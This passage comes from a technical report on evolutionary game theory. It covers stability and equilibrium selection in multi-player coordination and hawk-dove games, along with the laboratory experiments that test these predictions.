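Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, show what one can learn from the signs of the gains alone. Near x = 0, w has the sign of the first nonzero gain, and near x = 1 it has the sign of the last nonzero gain. The number of mixed equilibria equals the number of sign changes in the list G₀, G₁, …, or is smaller by an even number, if a point where w only touches zero is counted twice. A list of n gains can change sign at most n − 1 times, so an n-player game has at most n − 1 mixed equilibria.

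An ESS must meet more conditions than Maynard Smith's two, because a player can meet several mutants at once. One compares the payoffs of residents and mutants when all their co-players are residents, then, if they tie, when one co-player is a mutant, and so on up to n − 1 mutants. For games with two strategies, Bukowski and Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, prove a simpler test, that a mixture is an ESS exactly when w is positive just below it and negative just above it. They also show that in these games the ESSs are the same states that attract nearby populations under the replicator dynamics.

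With two or three players, a mixed equilibrium is an ESS exactly when w slopes downward there. With four, it can be an ESS even if the slope is zero. For example, if w(x) = −(x − 1/2)³, the slope at 1/2 is zero, but w still changes from positive to negative there, so the half-and-half mixture is an ESS.

### A stable mixture beside a stable pure state

Bukowski and Miękisz classify all symmetric three-player games with two strategies using three parameters, a, b and c, which have different meanings elsewhere in this report. In their notation, the gains are G₂ = a, G₁ = −b and G₀ = −c. For example, a = 1, b = 2 and c = −1 give G₂ = 1, G₁ = −2 and G₀ = 1.

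| | Both others play A | The others split | Both others play B |
|---|---|---|---|
| You play A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| You play B | 0 | 2 | −1 |

A is better by 1 if the two others agree with each other, and B is better by 2 if they don't. The incentive function is

w(x) = x² − 4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 6x² − 6x + 1

which is zero at x = 0.21 and x = 0.79. It starts at 1, falls through zero at 0.21 and rises through zero at 0.79. The mixture at 0.21 is therefore an ESS and the one at 0.79 is not. Since w(1) = 1, all-A is an ESS as well.

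This could not happen in a two-player game, where a mixed ESS is the only ESS and attracts every population that contains both strategies. Here the mixture at 0.21 attracts only populations with less than 79 per cent A-players. If pure A-players enter a population at the mixture, they die out if they make up less than 73 per cent of the total and take over if they make up more.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the mixture in this game too. Besides (A, A, A), the game has three strict equilibria in which one player plays A and the others play B. *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* lists the same four pure equilibria for one of its classes of three-player games, so the pattern is not specific to these payoffs. Player 1 plays A in both (A, A, A) and (A, B, B), so comparing them reduces to a two-player game between the others. Each of them gets 1 if both play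 A, 2 if both play B and 0 if they differ. B is better on both risk and payoff, so (A, B, B) dominates (A, A, A). The three equilibria with a single A-player tie by symmetry, and their average gives each player a one-third chance of playing A. As in hawk–dove, the symmetric path of the tracing procedure leads from that average to the stable mixture, at 0.21.

One can also compare the two ESSs with the potential function, which is the running total of w from 0 up to x. It rises where w is positive and falls where w is negative, so its local peaks are the ESSs. In this game it is

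x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

with a height of 0.096 at the mixture and 0 at all-A. The potential has a concrete meaning. Bukowski and Miękisz point out that one can turn any symmetric game with two strategies into a game in which all players always get the same payoff, without changing its equilibria or ESSs. In that version the average payoff never falls along a path of the replicator dynamics, and it equals n times the potential, apart from a constant.

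Stable mixtures of this kind arise naturally when a group needs some volunteers but not everyone. Suppose that three neighbours can clear a blocked path if at least two of them help. Everyone then gains 1, and each helper pays a cost of 0.32. Helping is worthwhile only if exactly one of the others helps, so the gains are −0.32, 0.68 and −0.32, and

w(x) = 2x(1 − x) − 0.32

Helping and not helping have equal payoffs when 20 or 80 per cent of the population help. If fewer than 20 per cent help at the start, helping dies out; if more do, the population settles at 80 per cent helpers. As the cost of helping rises, the two mixtures get closer, meet at 50 per cent when the cost reaches 0.5, and disappear above that. According to Peña and colleagues, Bach and colleagues found in 2006 that a family of public-goods games has such a critical cost, with two mixed equilibria below it and none above.

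### Two stable mixtures

Three-player games can have at most one mixed ESS, since a quadratic curve falls through zero at most once. With four players, w can be cubic. Bukowski and Miękisz construct a game with

w(x) = −(x − 1/4)(x − 1/2)(x − 3/4)

The gains from playing A instead of B, multiplied by 96, are 9, −13, 13 and −9 when zero, one, two and three of the other players play A. A is therefore the better choice when an even number of the others play it, and B when an odd number do. As the share of A players increases, the expected gain from playing A falls through zero at 1/4, rises through zero at 1/2 and falls through zero again at 3/4. The mixtures at 1/4 and 3/4 are both ESSs. A population that starts below 1/2 ends up at 1/4, and one that starts above 1/2 ends up at 3/4.

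Neither all-A nor all-B is an equilibrium here, so there is no need to ask which is riskier. The population still has a selection problem because two mixtures are stable. Swapping the names of the strategies turns one mixture into the other, so their basins of attraction are the same size, their potentials are equally high, and no simple test separates them.

### Three hunters and a stag

To see what happens to risk dominance, return to the stag hunt with n hunters. Hunting stag (A) pays 1 if all n hunt stag and nothing otherwise. Hunting hare (B) pays s, a number between 0 and 1, whatever the others do. A hunter gains from choosing stag only if all n − 1 others do, so

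w(x) = x^(n − 1) − s

The only mixed equilibrium is where x^(n − 1) equals s. The curve rises through zero there, so the mixture is unstable and all-stag and all-hare are the two ESSs. Stability is the same as with two hunters, but which ESS is less risky changes.

van Damme and Carlsson compare several theories on games of this kind. All of them reduce to the same question, which is how likely it is that everyone else hunts stag. If that probability is above s, the hunter should do the same. The theories differ in how they work out the probability.

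Harsanyi and Selten's belief-based definition carries over from the two-hunter game. A hunter chooses stag if the probability z that all-stag is the solution is above s. Since all values of z count as equally likely, each hunter's prior probability of choosing stag is 1 − s, independently of the rest. All-stag therefore risk-dominates all-hare if

(1 − s)^(n − 1) > s

In a global game, hunters again choose stag when their observation of s is below some cutoff. Consider a hunter whose observation is exactly at the cutoff. That observation is equally likely to be the lowest of the n, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. The number of others who hunt stag is therefore equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to n − 1, and the probability that all of them do is 1/n. So the hunters choose stag if

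1/n > s

van Damme notes that this is also the condition for all-stag to have the higher potential. The potential of all-stag minus that of all-hare is the integral of w from 0 to 1, which is 1/n − s.

The sizes of the basins give a third condition. All-stag has the larger one if x* is below one half, or equivalently if

(1/2)^(n − 1) > s

This is the condition under which stag is the better reply when every other hunter independently plays stag with probability one half. Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen used it as a theory of equilibrium selection, which they called resistance dominance.

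Güth also proposed comparing Nash products. Each hunter loses 1 − s by deviating alone from all-stag and s by deviating alone from all-hare, so this test favours stag whenever s is below one half, however many hunters there are. A hunter who was certain that the others would all make the same choice, with even chances of stag and hare, would also choose stag whenever s is below one half. Van Damme and Carlsson find it somewhat counterintuitive that the number of players makes no difference.

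For two hunters, all four conditions become s < 1/2. For three, suppose that s = 0.3.

| Test | What a hunter expects of the two others | Chance that both hunt stag | Favoured at s = 0.3 | Cutoff for 3 hunters | Cutoff for 10 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | They do the same thing, with even chances | 0.50 | Stag | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harsanyi and Selten | Each hunts stag with probability 0.7 | 0.49 | Stag | 0.38 | 0.18 |
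| Global games, potential | Zero, one or two stag hunters, all equally likely | 0.33 | Stag | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Basin size | Each tosses a coin | 0.25 | Hare | 0.25 | 0.002 |

At s = 0.3 the mixed equilibrium is at √0.3, or about 0.55. All-hare has the larger basin, although Harsanyi and Selten's definition, the global game and the potential all favour all-stag. If s rises to 0.35, the global game and the potential switch to hare as well, while Harsanyi and Selten's definition still favours stag. (Their complete 1988 theory selects stag at every s below 1, because it pays everyone more.)

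Van Damme and Carlsson trace the disagreement to what each theory assumes about how correlated the other players' choices are. The theories could agree in two-player games because a single opponent's choice has no other opponent's choice to correlate with. When two opponents each hunt stag half the time, the probability that both do so can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on how their choices are correlated.

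A small change in Harsanyi and Selten's assumptions can reverse which equilibrium is less risky. In their definition, a hunter believes that the others will either all hunt stag or all hunt hare. Güth objected that such beliefs may represent the strategic situation poorly, and suggested that a hunter hold a separate belief z about how likely each opponent is to hunt stag. With two opponents, the hunter chooses stag if the product of the two beliefs is above s. At s = 0.3 this happens with probability 0.34 instead of 0.7. The chance that both others hunt stag falls to 0.34², or about 0.11, and all-hare becomes the less risky equilibrium.

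The global-games condition has its own assumptions. Van Damme and Carlsson prove it when all values of s are equally likely beforehand and the hunters' errors are independent draws from one distribution. They had established the two-player result under weaker conditions, and left open whether the n-player cutoff survives without these. The kind of uncertainty also matters, as it did with two hunters. If each hunter has a separate small chance δ of meeting an irresistible hare, everyone else can keep hunting stag as long as

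(1 − δ)^(n − 1) ≥ s

With δ = 0.01 and s = 0.5, groups of up to 69 hunters can cooperate, whereas in the global game no group larger than two can.

### The midpoint and the average of a curve

The cutoffs also differ for a geometric reason. Each test asks whether w is positive, but at a different place or over a different range. For three hunters and s = 0.3, w(x) = x² − 0.3, and the results are

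- at the midpoint, w(1/2) = 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05
- on average from 0 to 1, 1/3 − 0.3 = 0.033
- at Harsanyi and Selten's prior, w(0.7) = 0.49 − 0.3 = 0.19

The sign of w(1/2) determines which basin is larger, because w crosses zero only once. The sign of the average of w determines which equilibrium has the higher potential. When w is linear, as in any two-player coordination game, w(1/2) equals the average. Harsanyi and Selten's prior is then 1 − x*, which is as far from the midpoint as x* but on the other side, so w there is exactly twice w(1/2). All three numbers therefore have the same sign when w is linear, but their signs can differ when w is nonlinear.

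The average of w over all x is also the simple average of the gains G₀ to G_{n−1}. A player at the cutoff of a global game calculates the same average, because that player considers every number of A-players among the others equally likely. A model in which each of the others tosses a coin gives more weight to even splits and less to the extremes. In a stag hunt where stag pays only if everyone hunts it, a hunter who assumes coin tosses is therefore more pessimistic about stag than a hunter at the cutoff.

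If w bends the other way, the order of the cutoffs reverses. Suppose that two stag hunters out of three are enough, so that hunting stag pays 1 if at least one of the others joins in. Then

w(x) = 2x − x² − s

and stag has the larger basin if s < 0.75, the higher potential if s < 0.67, and is risk-dominant by Harsanyi and Selten's definition if s < 0.62. At s = 0.7 only the basin test favours stag.

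Fronts between neighbouring groups of stag and hare hunters give yet another cutoff, because the integral that sets their direction gives the middle of the curve more weight than the plain average does. With n hunters, stag advances if

s < 6 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

which is 0.5 for two hunters and exactly 0.3 for three. In the example, therefore, a front between the two groups stands still.

The same disagreement arises in finite populations. Fixation probabilities depend on the average of w, so at s = 0.3 a large population with exponential fitness and very rare mutation spends more time at all-stag. Counting the simultaneous mutations needed to leave each state favours all-hare instead, because that count depends on x*. In such games one can't say that "evolution selects the risk-dominant equilibrium" without specifying the evolutionary process.

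The tests still give different cutoffs in larger groups. Suppose the payoff of hunting stag is the square of the share of the group that does so. If each member hunts stag with probability x, the expected payoff of hunting stag approaches x² as the group grows, and van Damme and Carlsson's formulas again give cutoffs of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.25.

### Kim's condition for three players

Kim (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection in n-Person Coordination Games*, applied Harsanyi and Selten's definition to games with two strategies and two strict symmetric equilibria. For three players, in Bukowski and Miękisz's notation with a and c both positive, A risk-dominates B if

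a³ > 2abc + c³

The condition follows from the same reasoning as in the stag hunt. The threshold for z now satisfies az = c(1 − z), so each player's prior probability of choosing A is a/(a + c). Substituting this probability into w gives (a³ − 2abc − c³)/(a + c)², which is positive exactly when Kim's inequality holds.

A has the larger basin exactly when w(1/2) > 0, or a > 2b + c. Bukowski and Miękisz prove that if b is positive, a strategy A with the larger basin also risk-dominates. The converse fails in their example with a = 4, b = 1 and c = 3. Kim's inequality holds (64 against 51), so A is risk-dominant, but the basin condition fails (4 against 5). The mixed equilibrium is at 0.54, so A has the smaller basin. The average of w is (a − b − c)/3, which is zero here, so the two equilibria have the same potential.

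If b is negative, the same statement holds with A and B exchanged. The two conditions are equivalent if w is a straight line, so the criteria can disagree only if w is curved. They can also agree when w is curved. If b = 0, for example, w is curved unless a = c, but both conditions reduce to a > c because a split between the other two players gives no reason to prefer either strategy.

Many authors still define risk dominance by basin size, whatever the number of players. For three-player stag hunts, *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2023) calls the equilibrium with the larger basin risk-dominant. The paper's claims about where populations end up do not depend on this label, but a reader who takes the term in Harsanyi and Selten's sense would sometimes misidentify which equilibrium it refers to.

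### How many mixed equilibria to expect

An n-player game can have up to n − 1 mixed equilibria. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (2010) counted the equilibria in games with randomly drawn payoffs and found that few of these games had many equilibria.

For three players, *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) gives the probability of two mixed equilibria as 61/450, or about 13.6 per cent, when payoffs are drawn uniformly from the same interval. The probability of exactly one is 50 per cent, since this happens whenever G₀ and G₂ have opposite signs. A single mixed equilibrium is stable half the time. When there are two, one of them is always stable and exists beside a pure ESS. A random three-player game therefore has a mixed ESS with probability 25 + 13.6 = 38.6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for two players.

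For four players, *On the distribution of the number of internal equilibria in random evolutionary games* (2017) calculates the whole distribution.

| Mixed equilibria in a random four-player game | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| One | 48.3% |
| Two | 22.3% |
| Three | 1.7% |

Half of the games with three mixed equilibria have two stable ones, and in the other half the middle one is the only mixed ESS. A pair of stable mixtures like the one at 1/4 and 3/4 therefore occurs in fewer than one random game in a hundred. By the same reasoning, a four-player game has at least one mixed ESS about 48 per cent of the time.

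The average number of mixed equilibria grows slowly with the number of players, n. Duong and Han (2024) report in *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices* that for normally distributed payoffs it is close to √((n − 1)/2) when n is large. With 101 players, that is about 7 of a possible 100. About half of these equilibria are stable, because w alternates between rising and falling through zero. Duong and Han (2014) showed in *On the expected number of equilibria in a multi-player multi-strategy evolutionary game* that the probability of having the maximum number of mixed equilibria falls to zero as n grows.

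These figures are for symmetric games, where only the number of A-players matters. If it also matters which co-player chooses A, for example because one is the leader, the average is lower. In *Random evolutionary games and random polynomials*, Duong and Han (2023) prove that the average is then exactly √(n − 1)/2, or 5 with 101 players. For large n the result hardly depends on the distribution of the payoffs. They conjecture, from numerical evidence, that the same is true of symmetric games. Song and colleagues simulated games in which several populations play in pairs. Adding a third population made equilibria rarer in which every population mixes, but made it more common to have several stable states.

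Random payoffs are a useful benchmark but a poor description of the games that biologists and economists study. Peña and colleagues observe that in most of those games the gains change sign at most twice, because a contribution usually matters most near some threshold and less on either side of it. Such games have at most two mixed equilibria, however many people play, and at most one of them is stable.

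## Laboratory tests

Experimenters pay people according to their payoffs in these games and watch what they choose over many rounds. These experiments can show whether a group settles at x*, whether the outcome depends on which side of x* the group starts, and whether dividing the players into two roles stops the mixing. But a session lasts only an hour or two, so it cannot show which equilibrium would prevail over the thousands or millions of rounds in some models of mutation.

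### Three stag hunts with the same threshold

*Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, 2001) compared three games in which x* is 0.8. In each game, 64 people played in groups of eight for 75 rounds, with a random partner from the group in each round.

| Game | a, b, c, d | w(x) | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
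| Steep | 45, 0, 35, 40 | 50x − 40 | 53% | 31% |
| Medium | 45, 0, 40, 20 | 25x − 20 | 70% | 55% |
| Shallow | 45, 0, 42, 12 | 15x − 12 | 75% | 71% |

The three games differ in how many points a player loses by choosing the worse action. If half the group hunts stag, a player who hunts stag instead of hare earns on average 15 fewer points in the steep game, 7.5 fewer in the medium one and 4.5 fewer in the shallow one.

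Neither risk dominance nor evolutionary stability distinguishes between the three games. In each, stag and hare are both ESSs, their basins of attraction meet at 0.8, and hare is risk-dominant, with a Nash product 16 times that of stag. Payoff dominance selects stag in all three. Under the replicator equation, only the speed of adjustment should differ, because the population moves in proportion to the slope of w.

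The shares of stag in the table come from Dal Bó and colleagues, who pooled data from eight earlier experiments. (The shallow row includes another 64 people who played a game whose payoffs differed only in unit and zero point.) The average share of stag began below the threshold of 0.8 in all three games and declined in each, fastest where mistakes cost most. This fits the evolutionary prediction. Groups varied widely, however, and in round 8 the share of stag ranged from 0 to 75 per cent across groups in the steep game and from 38 to 100 per cent in the shallow one.

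The speed of learning cannot explain why stag was already less common in the steep game in round 1. The games also differ in more than the points lost by a mistake. The better equilibrium gives each player only 5 points more than the other equilibrium in the steep game, but 33 more in the shallow one. Stag is also riskier relative to hare in the steep game. Stag's payoff varies by 45 points with the partner's choice in both games, while hare's varies by 5 points in the steep game and 30 in the shallow one.

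Dubois, Willinger and Nguyen Van (2008), in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, separated the two effects using 192 players and three more games, all with x* = 0.8. When they made stag riskier relative to hare without changing the cost of mistakes, hare became much more common. When they raised the cost of mistakes without changing the relative riskiness, the frequencies of stag and hare stayed the same, but players chose the best reply more often and responded more to earlier rounds. The cost of mistakes therefore seems to affect how closely people follow the incentives more than which equilibrium they favour.

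Some theories select an equilibrium by counting mistakes, assuming that all mistakes are equally likely. These players made fewer mistakes when a mistake reduced their payoff more, which is evidence against that assumption.

### Sixteen stag hunts at once

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight experiments with 970 players and 18 treatments. Stag was risk-dominant in only two treatments, and in those 96 to 100 per cent of players chose it by round 8. Where hare was risk-dominant, the share of players choosing stag in round 8 ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. The threshold x* does not account for this variation either, since the share choosing stag ranged from 13 to 71 per cent across five different payoff tables with x* = 0.8. This may be partly due to how players were matched, as stag was more common when the same two people could expect to meet more often.

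Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 70 students played 16 stag hunts in each of 15 rounds. Each student played all 16 games in a round with the same partner and had a new partner every round. Two stag hunters always got 90 each, and two hare hunters got 60 each. The games varied in what a lone stag hunter got (b) and what a hare hunter got when the partner hunted stag (c).

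Payoff dominance predicts stag in all 16 games, and risk dominance predicts it in the eight where x* is below one half. The evolutionary account predicts that stag will spread if its initial share is above x* and decline if it is below. Each cell gives the percentage of stag choices in rounds 1 and 15, with x* in brackets, also as a percentage.

| | b = 40 | b = 30 | b = 20 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
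| c = 85 | 60 → 50 (80) | 51 → 21 (86) | 39 → 11 (89) | 40 → 9 (91) |
| c = 65 | 73 → 84 (44) | 56 → 36 (55) | 47 → 20 (62) | 44 → 10 (67) |
| c = 45 | 84 → 96 (31) | 74 → 80 (40) | 59 → 40 (47) | 43 → 19 (53) |
| c = 25 | 84 → 97 (24) | 81 → 96 (32) | 73 → 91 (38) | 63 → 57 (43) |

Whether the share of players choosing stag started above or below x* predicts whether it rose or fell in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, it started above x* and still fell. Risk dominance predicts the majority's choice in round 15 about as well. It fails only where c = 45 and b = 20. Where c = 85 and b = 40, the players split evenly.

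Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to coordinate on stag. Results varied widely between sessions of the same game. With c = 25 and b = 10, stag rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another. They find that the size of stag's basin, 1 − x*, is a better guide than a yes-or-no test of risk dominance. In their new experiment, basin size mattered a great deal where stag was risk-dominant and very little where it was not.

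People also chose differently when they played a game alone rather than alongside others. Another 68 students played only the game with c = 65 and b = 20, in which hare is risk-dominant. Stag became more common over time and reached high levels, although only 20 per cent chose it when the same game was one of 16. To test whether the larger number of choices had confused people, Dal Bó and colleagues gave others a single game with five strategies, and these players behaved much like those with two strategies. A better explanation is that people's choices in each game were influenced by the other games. In round 1, people chose stag more often in a game if the games next to it on the screen had larger stag basins.

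Attitudes to risk, which in theory shift the threshold, made little difference. In one treatment, 70 students earned points that were percentage chances of winning $35, so a player who wanted the best chance of the prize should maximise average points. By round 15 their choices did not differ significantly from those of students who earned money directly. However, Berninghaus, Todorova and Vogt found in *How Sensitive is Strategy Selection in Coordination Games?* that players chose the risk-dominant strategy more often if they had first rated their own attitude to risk.

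The result that is hardest to explain with Harsanyi and Selten's theory comes from a game in which their two principles agree. In *Why do experimental subjects choose an equilibrium*, Keser and Vogt (2000) gave people a coordination game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but only half of them chose the strategy that leads to it. Keser and Vogt explain this with a modified version of risk dominance. The finding is unusual, since nearly everyone in the pooled data played such an equilibrium by round 8, but a similar result occurred in Dal Bó and colleagues' game with c = 45 and b = 20.

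Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, designed an experiment to measure the effects of payoff dominance and risk dominance separately, without the influence of feedback, repetition and complexity. Each had a significant, independent effect on choices, which helps explain why neither principle alone predicts the data. Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, proposes relative salience as another criterion for the same conflict between a better outcome and a safer one.

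All of these experiments are too short to test the prediction that a population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the very long run. In the game with c = 45 and b = 20, for example, stag is risk-dominant. If 16 people had settled on hare, nine of them would have to hunt stag by mistake in the same round before stag became the best reply for everyone. The experiment lasted 15 rounds, but if each person makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time, that would happen only about once in 60 million rounds.

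### Coordination in large groups

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran a well-known series of coordination experiments that Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, later examined with the tools of evolutionary game theory. In one set, 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, and each earned, in dollars,

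0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Every common effort is a strict equilibrium.

Payoff dominance selects an effort of 7. The game restricted to any two efforts is the stag hunt with n hunters from the previous section, with a sure payoff of s = 1/2. By Harsanyi and Selten's condition, however, the lower effort is risk-dominant in any group of more than two players, and the two efforts tie when there are only two.

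The evolutionary prediction depends on how players are grouped. If they are drawn from a large population into separate groups, all seven efforts are ESSs, because each is a strict equilibrium. Crawford argues that the students are better described as a whole population playing one game. Suppose that all choose 7 and one of them drops to 6. That student's payoff falls from $1.30 to $1.20, but everyone else's falls to $1.10. The deviant now earns more than the others, so the lower effort would spread. Only an effort of 1 is safe from this kind of invasion, so it is the only ESS in this case.

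The students' efforts varied widely at first, but by the tenth round 72 per cent were choosing 1. Van Huyck and his colleagues then removed the cost of effort for the same groups. In the next round 84 per cent chose an effort of 7, and by the fifth round without the cost 96 per cent did. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent were choosing 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game and lowered their efforts because they were unsure what the others would choose.

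The results were different in pairs. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, efforts drifted without a clear trend. This agrees with both the tie in risk dominance and Crawford's calculation that every effort is an ESS if at least four people are matched at random in pairs. When the pairs stayed together, 90 per cent of students reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. Crawford treats this case separately because a player with a fixed partner can choose a high effort to encourage the partner to do the same.

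In a second set of experiments, usually with groups of nine, payoffs depended on the group's median effort. Each student earned more if the median was high but lost money for being far from it. A single player cannot move the median once all choose the same effort, so every common effort is an ESS. The Nash products also tie, because a player loses 45 cents by deviating alone from effort 7 to 4 or from 4 to 7. Neither criterion therefore selects an equilibrium. With few exceptions, the groups converged on the first-round median within five to ten rounds.

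Crawford interprets the success of the ESS prediction cautiously. If a few players could choose a low effort without harming the rest, an effort of 7 would become an ESS, but he doubts that people would behave very differently. The ESS concept also does not account for first-round choices, which mattered greatly in the median game. He therefore prefers a learning model that explicitly includes people's uncertainty about one another.

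### One population of hawks and doves, or two

In hawk–dove, the two criteria give different answers about whether roles matter. Oprea and colleagues tested this with the payoffs a = 0, b = 15, c = 3 and d = 9, which give w(x) = 6 − 9x and x* = 2/3. In eight sessions, 94 students played 20 periods of two minutes each. They could switch between hawk and dove at any moment and saw their payoffs change immediately.

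In half of the periods, each student played against everyone else in the session. In the other half, the experimenters split the session into two groups, and each student played only against the other group. The screen looked the same in both cases, and nobody told the students which matching was in use, so they could not consciously agree to behave differently.

Evolutionary stability makes the same prediction as Harsanyi and Selten's theory when everyone in a population can meet everyone else. The predictions differ when there are two groups and members of one meet only members of the other. The mixed equilibrium is then a saddle point, but Harsanyi and Selten's theory still selects it.

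| At the end of a period | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk share predicted by evolutionary stability | 67% | 100% in one group, 0% in the other |
| Hawk share predicted by Harsanyi and Selten | 67% | 67% in both groups |
| Observed hawk share overall | 69% | 58% |
| Observed gap between the two groups | 23 points | 60 points |
| Observed payoffs, as a share of the maximum | 55% | 77% |

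The single population reached two thirds within seconds and stayed close to it. The gap of 23 percentage points between its two halves is about what chance would produce, since two random samples of six from this population differ by 21 points on average. With two groups, the gap kept growing throughout the period. The students moved towards an equilibrium in which one group earns 15 and the other 3, although the group that would earn 3 had good reason to resist it. The separation was incomplete, but it is strong evidence against the mixed equilibrium as a prediction for two populations.

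Oprea and colleagues report different results from an earlier experiment, Friedman's 1996 study, in which groups played 10 to 16 rounds of each game. Two populations stayed within two players of the mixture in 81 per cent of cases and came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14 per cent. These results seem to support Harsanyi and Selten, but a population can linger near an unstable mixture, and 16 rounds may be too few for it to leave.

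The continuous design also tests whether the starting point matters. At the beginning of each period, the computer gave every student a random action, which sometimes put one group above two thirds hawks and the other below. In theory, the group that starts above two thirds should become the hawks.

- In 19 periods, this was the group that had been more hawkish at the end of the previous period. It became the more hawkish group again in 17 of them.
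- In 20 periods it was the other group, and the roles reversed in 11.
- In 19 further periods, both groups started on the same side of two thirds. The previous pattern returned in 16.

The starting point therefore had a large effect, but so did memory of the previous period, which the theory leaves out.

The size of the loss from a mistake explains some of the remaining pattern. In a single population where two thirds play hawk, hawk and dove earn the same payoff, and only about 60 per cent of students were playing the better reply at any moment. With two groups, this figure rose to about 80 per cent. A student facing only doves loses 6 by choosing dove, while a student facing only hawks loses 3 by choosing hawk. Consistent with this, the more hawkish group came closer to its pure strategy.

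Most students in the single population did not seem to randomise. Some mainly played hawk and others mainly played dove, and their combined play matched the mixture. Such experiments can therefore show that a group is at x* without showing that any individual plays it.

### Groups that meet each other part of the time

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, studied cases between one population and two. They used the same payoffs and varied κ, the weight on a player's contests with the other group. The mixed equilibrium becomes unstable when κ exceeds one half, as it is in contests between owners and intruders.

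Their theory adds a region in which only one group plays a pure strategy. Suppose that all members of one group are hawks and a share y of the other are. In the other group, hawk then pays more than dove by

6 − 9[(1 − κ)y + κ]

which is zero at y = (2/3 − κ)/(1 − κ). At κ = 0.6 this is one sixth, so one group should consist entirely of hawks and the other of one sixth hawks. From κ = 2/3 upwards, the other group should have no hawks at all. Harsanyi and Selten's theory predicts two thirds hawks in both groups at every κ.

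The 144 participants played in six sessions, each with two groups of 12. They played for 210 seconds at each of six values of κ, in varying order, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups each time. The table gives the difference between the two groups' hawk shares over the last 60 seconds.

| κ | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 in every session |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions; about 0.15 in the others |
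| 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions; 0.45 in the other |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

Moderate contact with another group therefore left the mixture intact, as the evolutionary theory predicts. When κ was above one half, the groups separated, but less than predicted at κ = 0.6, and the value of κ at which they separated differed between sessions. The gap between the groups was significantly larger at κ = 0.6 than at 0.4, and at 0.8 than at 0.6. Both comparisons have a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible for this test with six sessions.

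In the treatments with a stable mixture, the hawk share was somewhat below two thirds. Risk aversion would have this effect, since hawk's payoff ranges from 0 to 15 and dove's only from 3 to 9. But Oprea and colleagues found no such shortfall with the same payoffs.

The dovish group was again less consistent. At κ = 1, hawks made up at least 96 per cent of the more hawkish group in every session, but still almost 20 per cent of the other group in several. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some members of the dovish group deliberately played hawk at a loss to push both groups towards the equilibrium that favours their group. At κ = 0.8, the two groups swapped roles several times in some sessions.

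Differences between the groups might shorten such struggles. When one side has more at stake, risk dominance selects a pure equilibrium instead of the mixed one. In *Risk dominance selects the leader*, Cabrales, Garcia-Fontes and Motta (2000) tested this with six versions of the battle of the sexes, one symmetric and five with increasingly unequal payoffs, and their results support risk dominance. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq consider two populations that compete for a scarce resource. When one population is made stronger, the weaker one loses less from miscoordination, and the researchers conclude that inequality need not make coordination harder.
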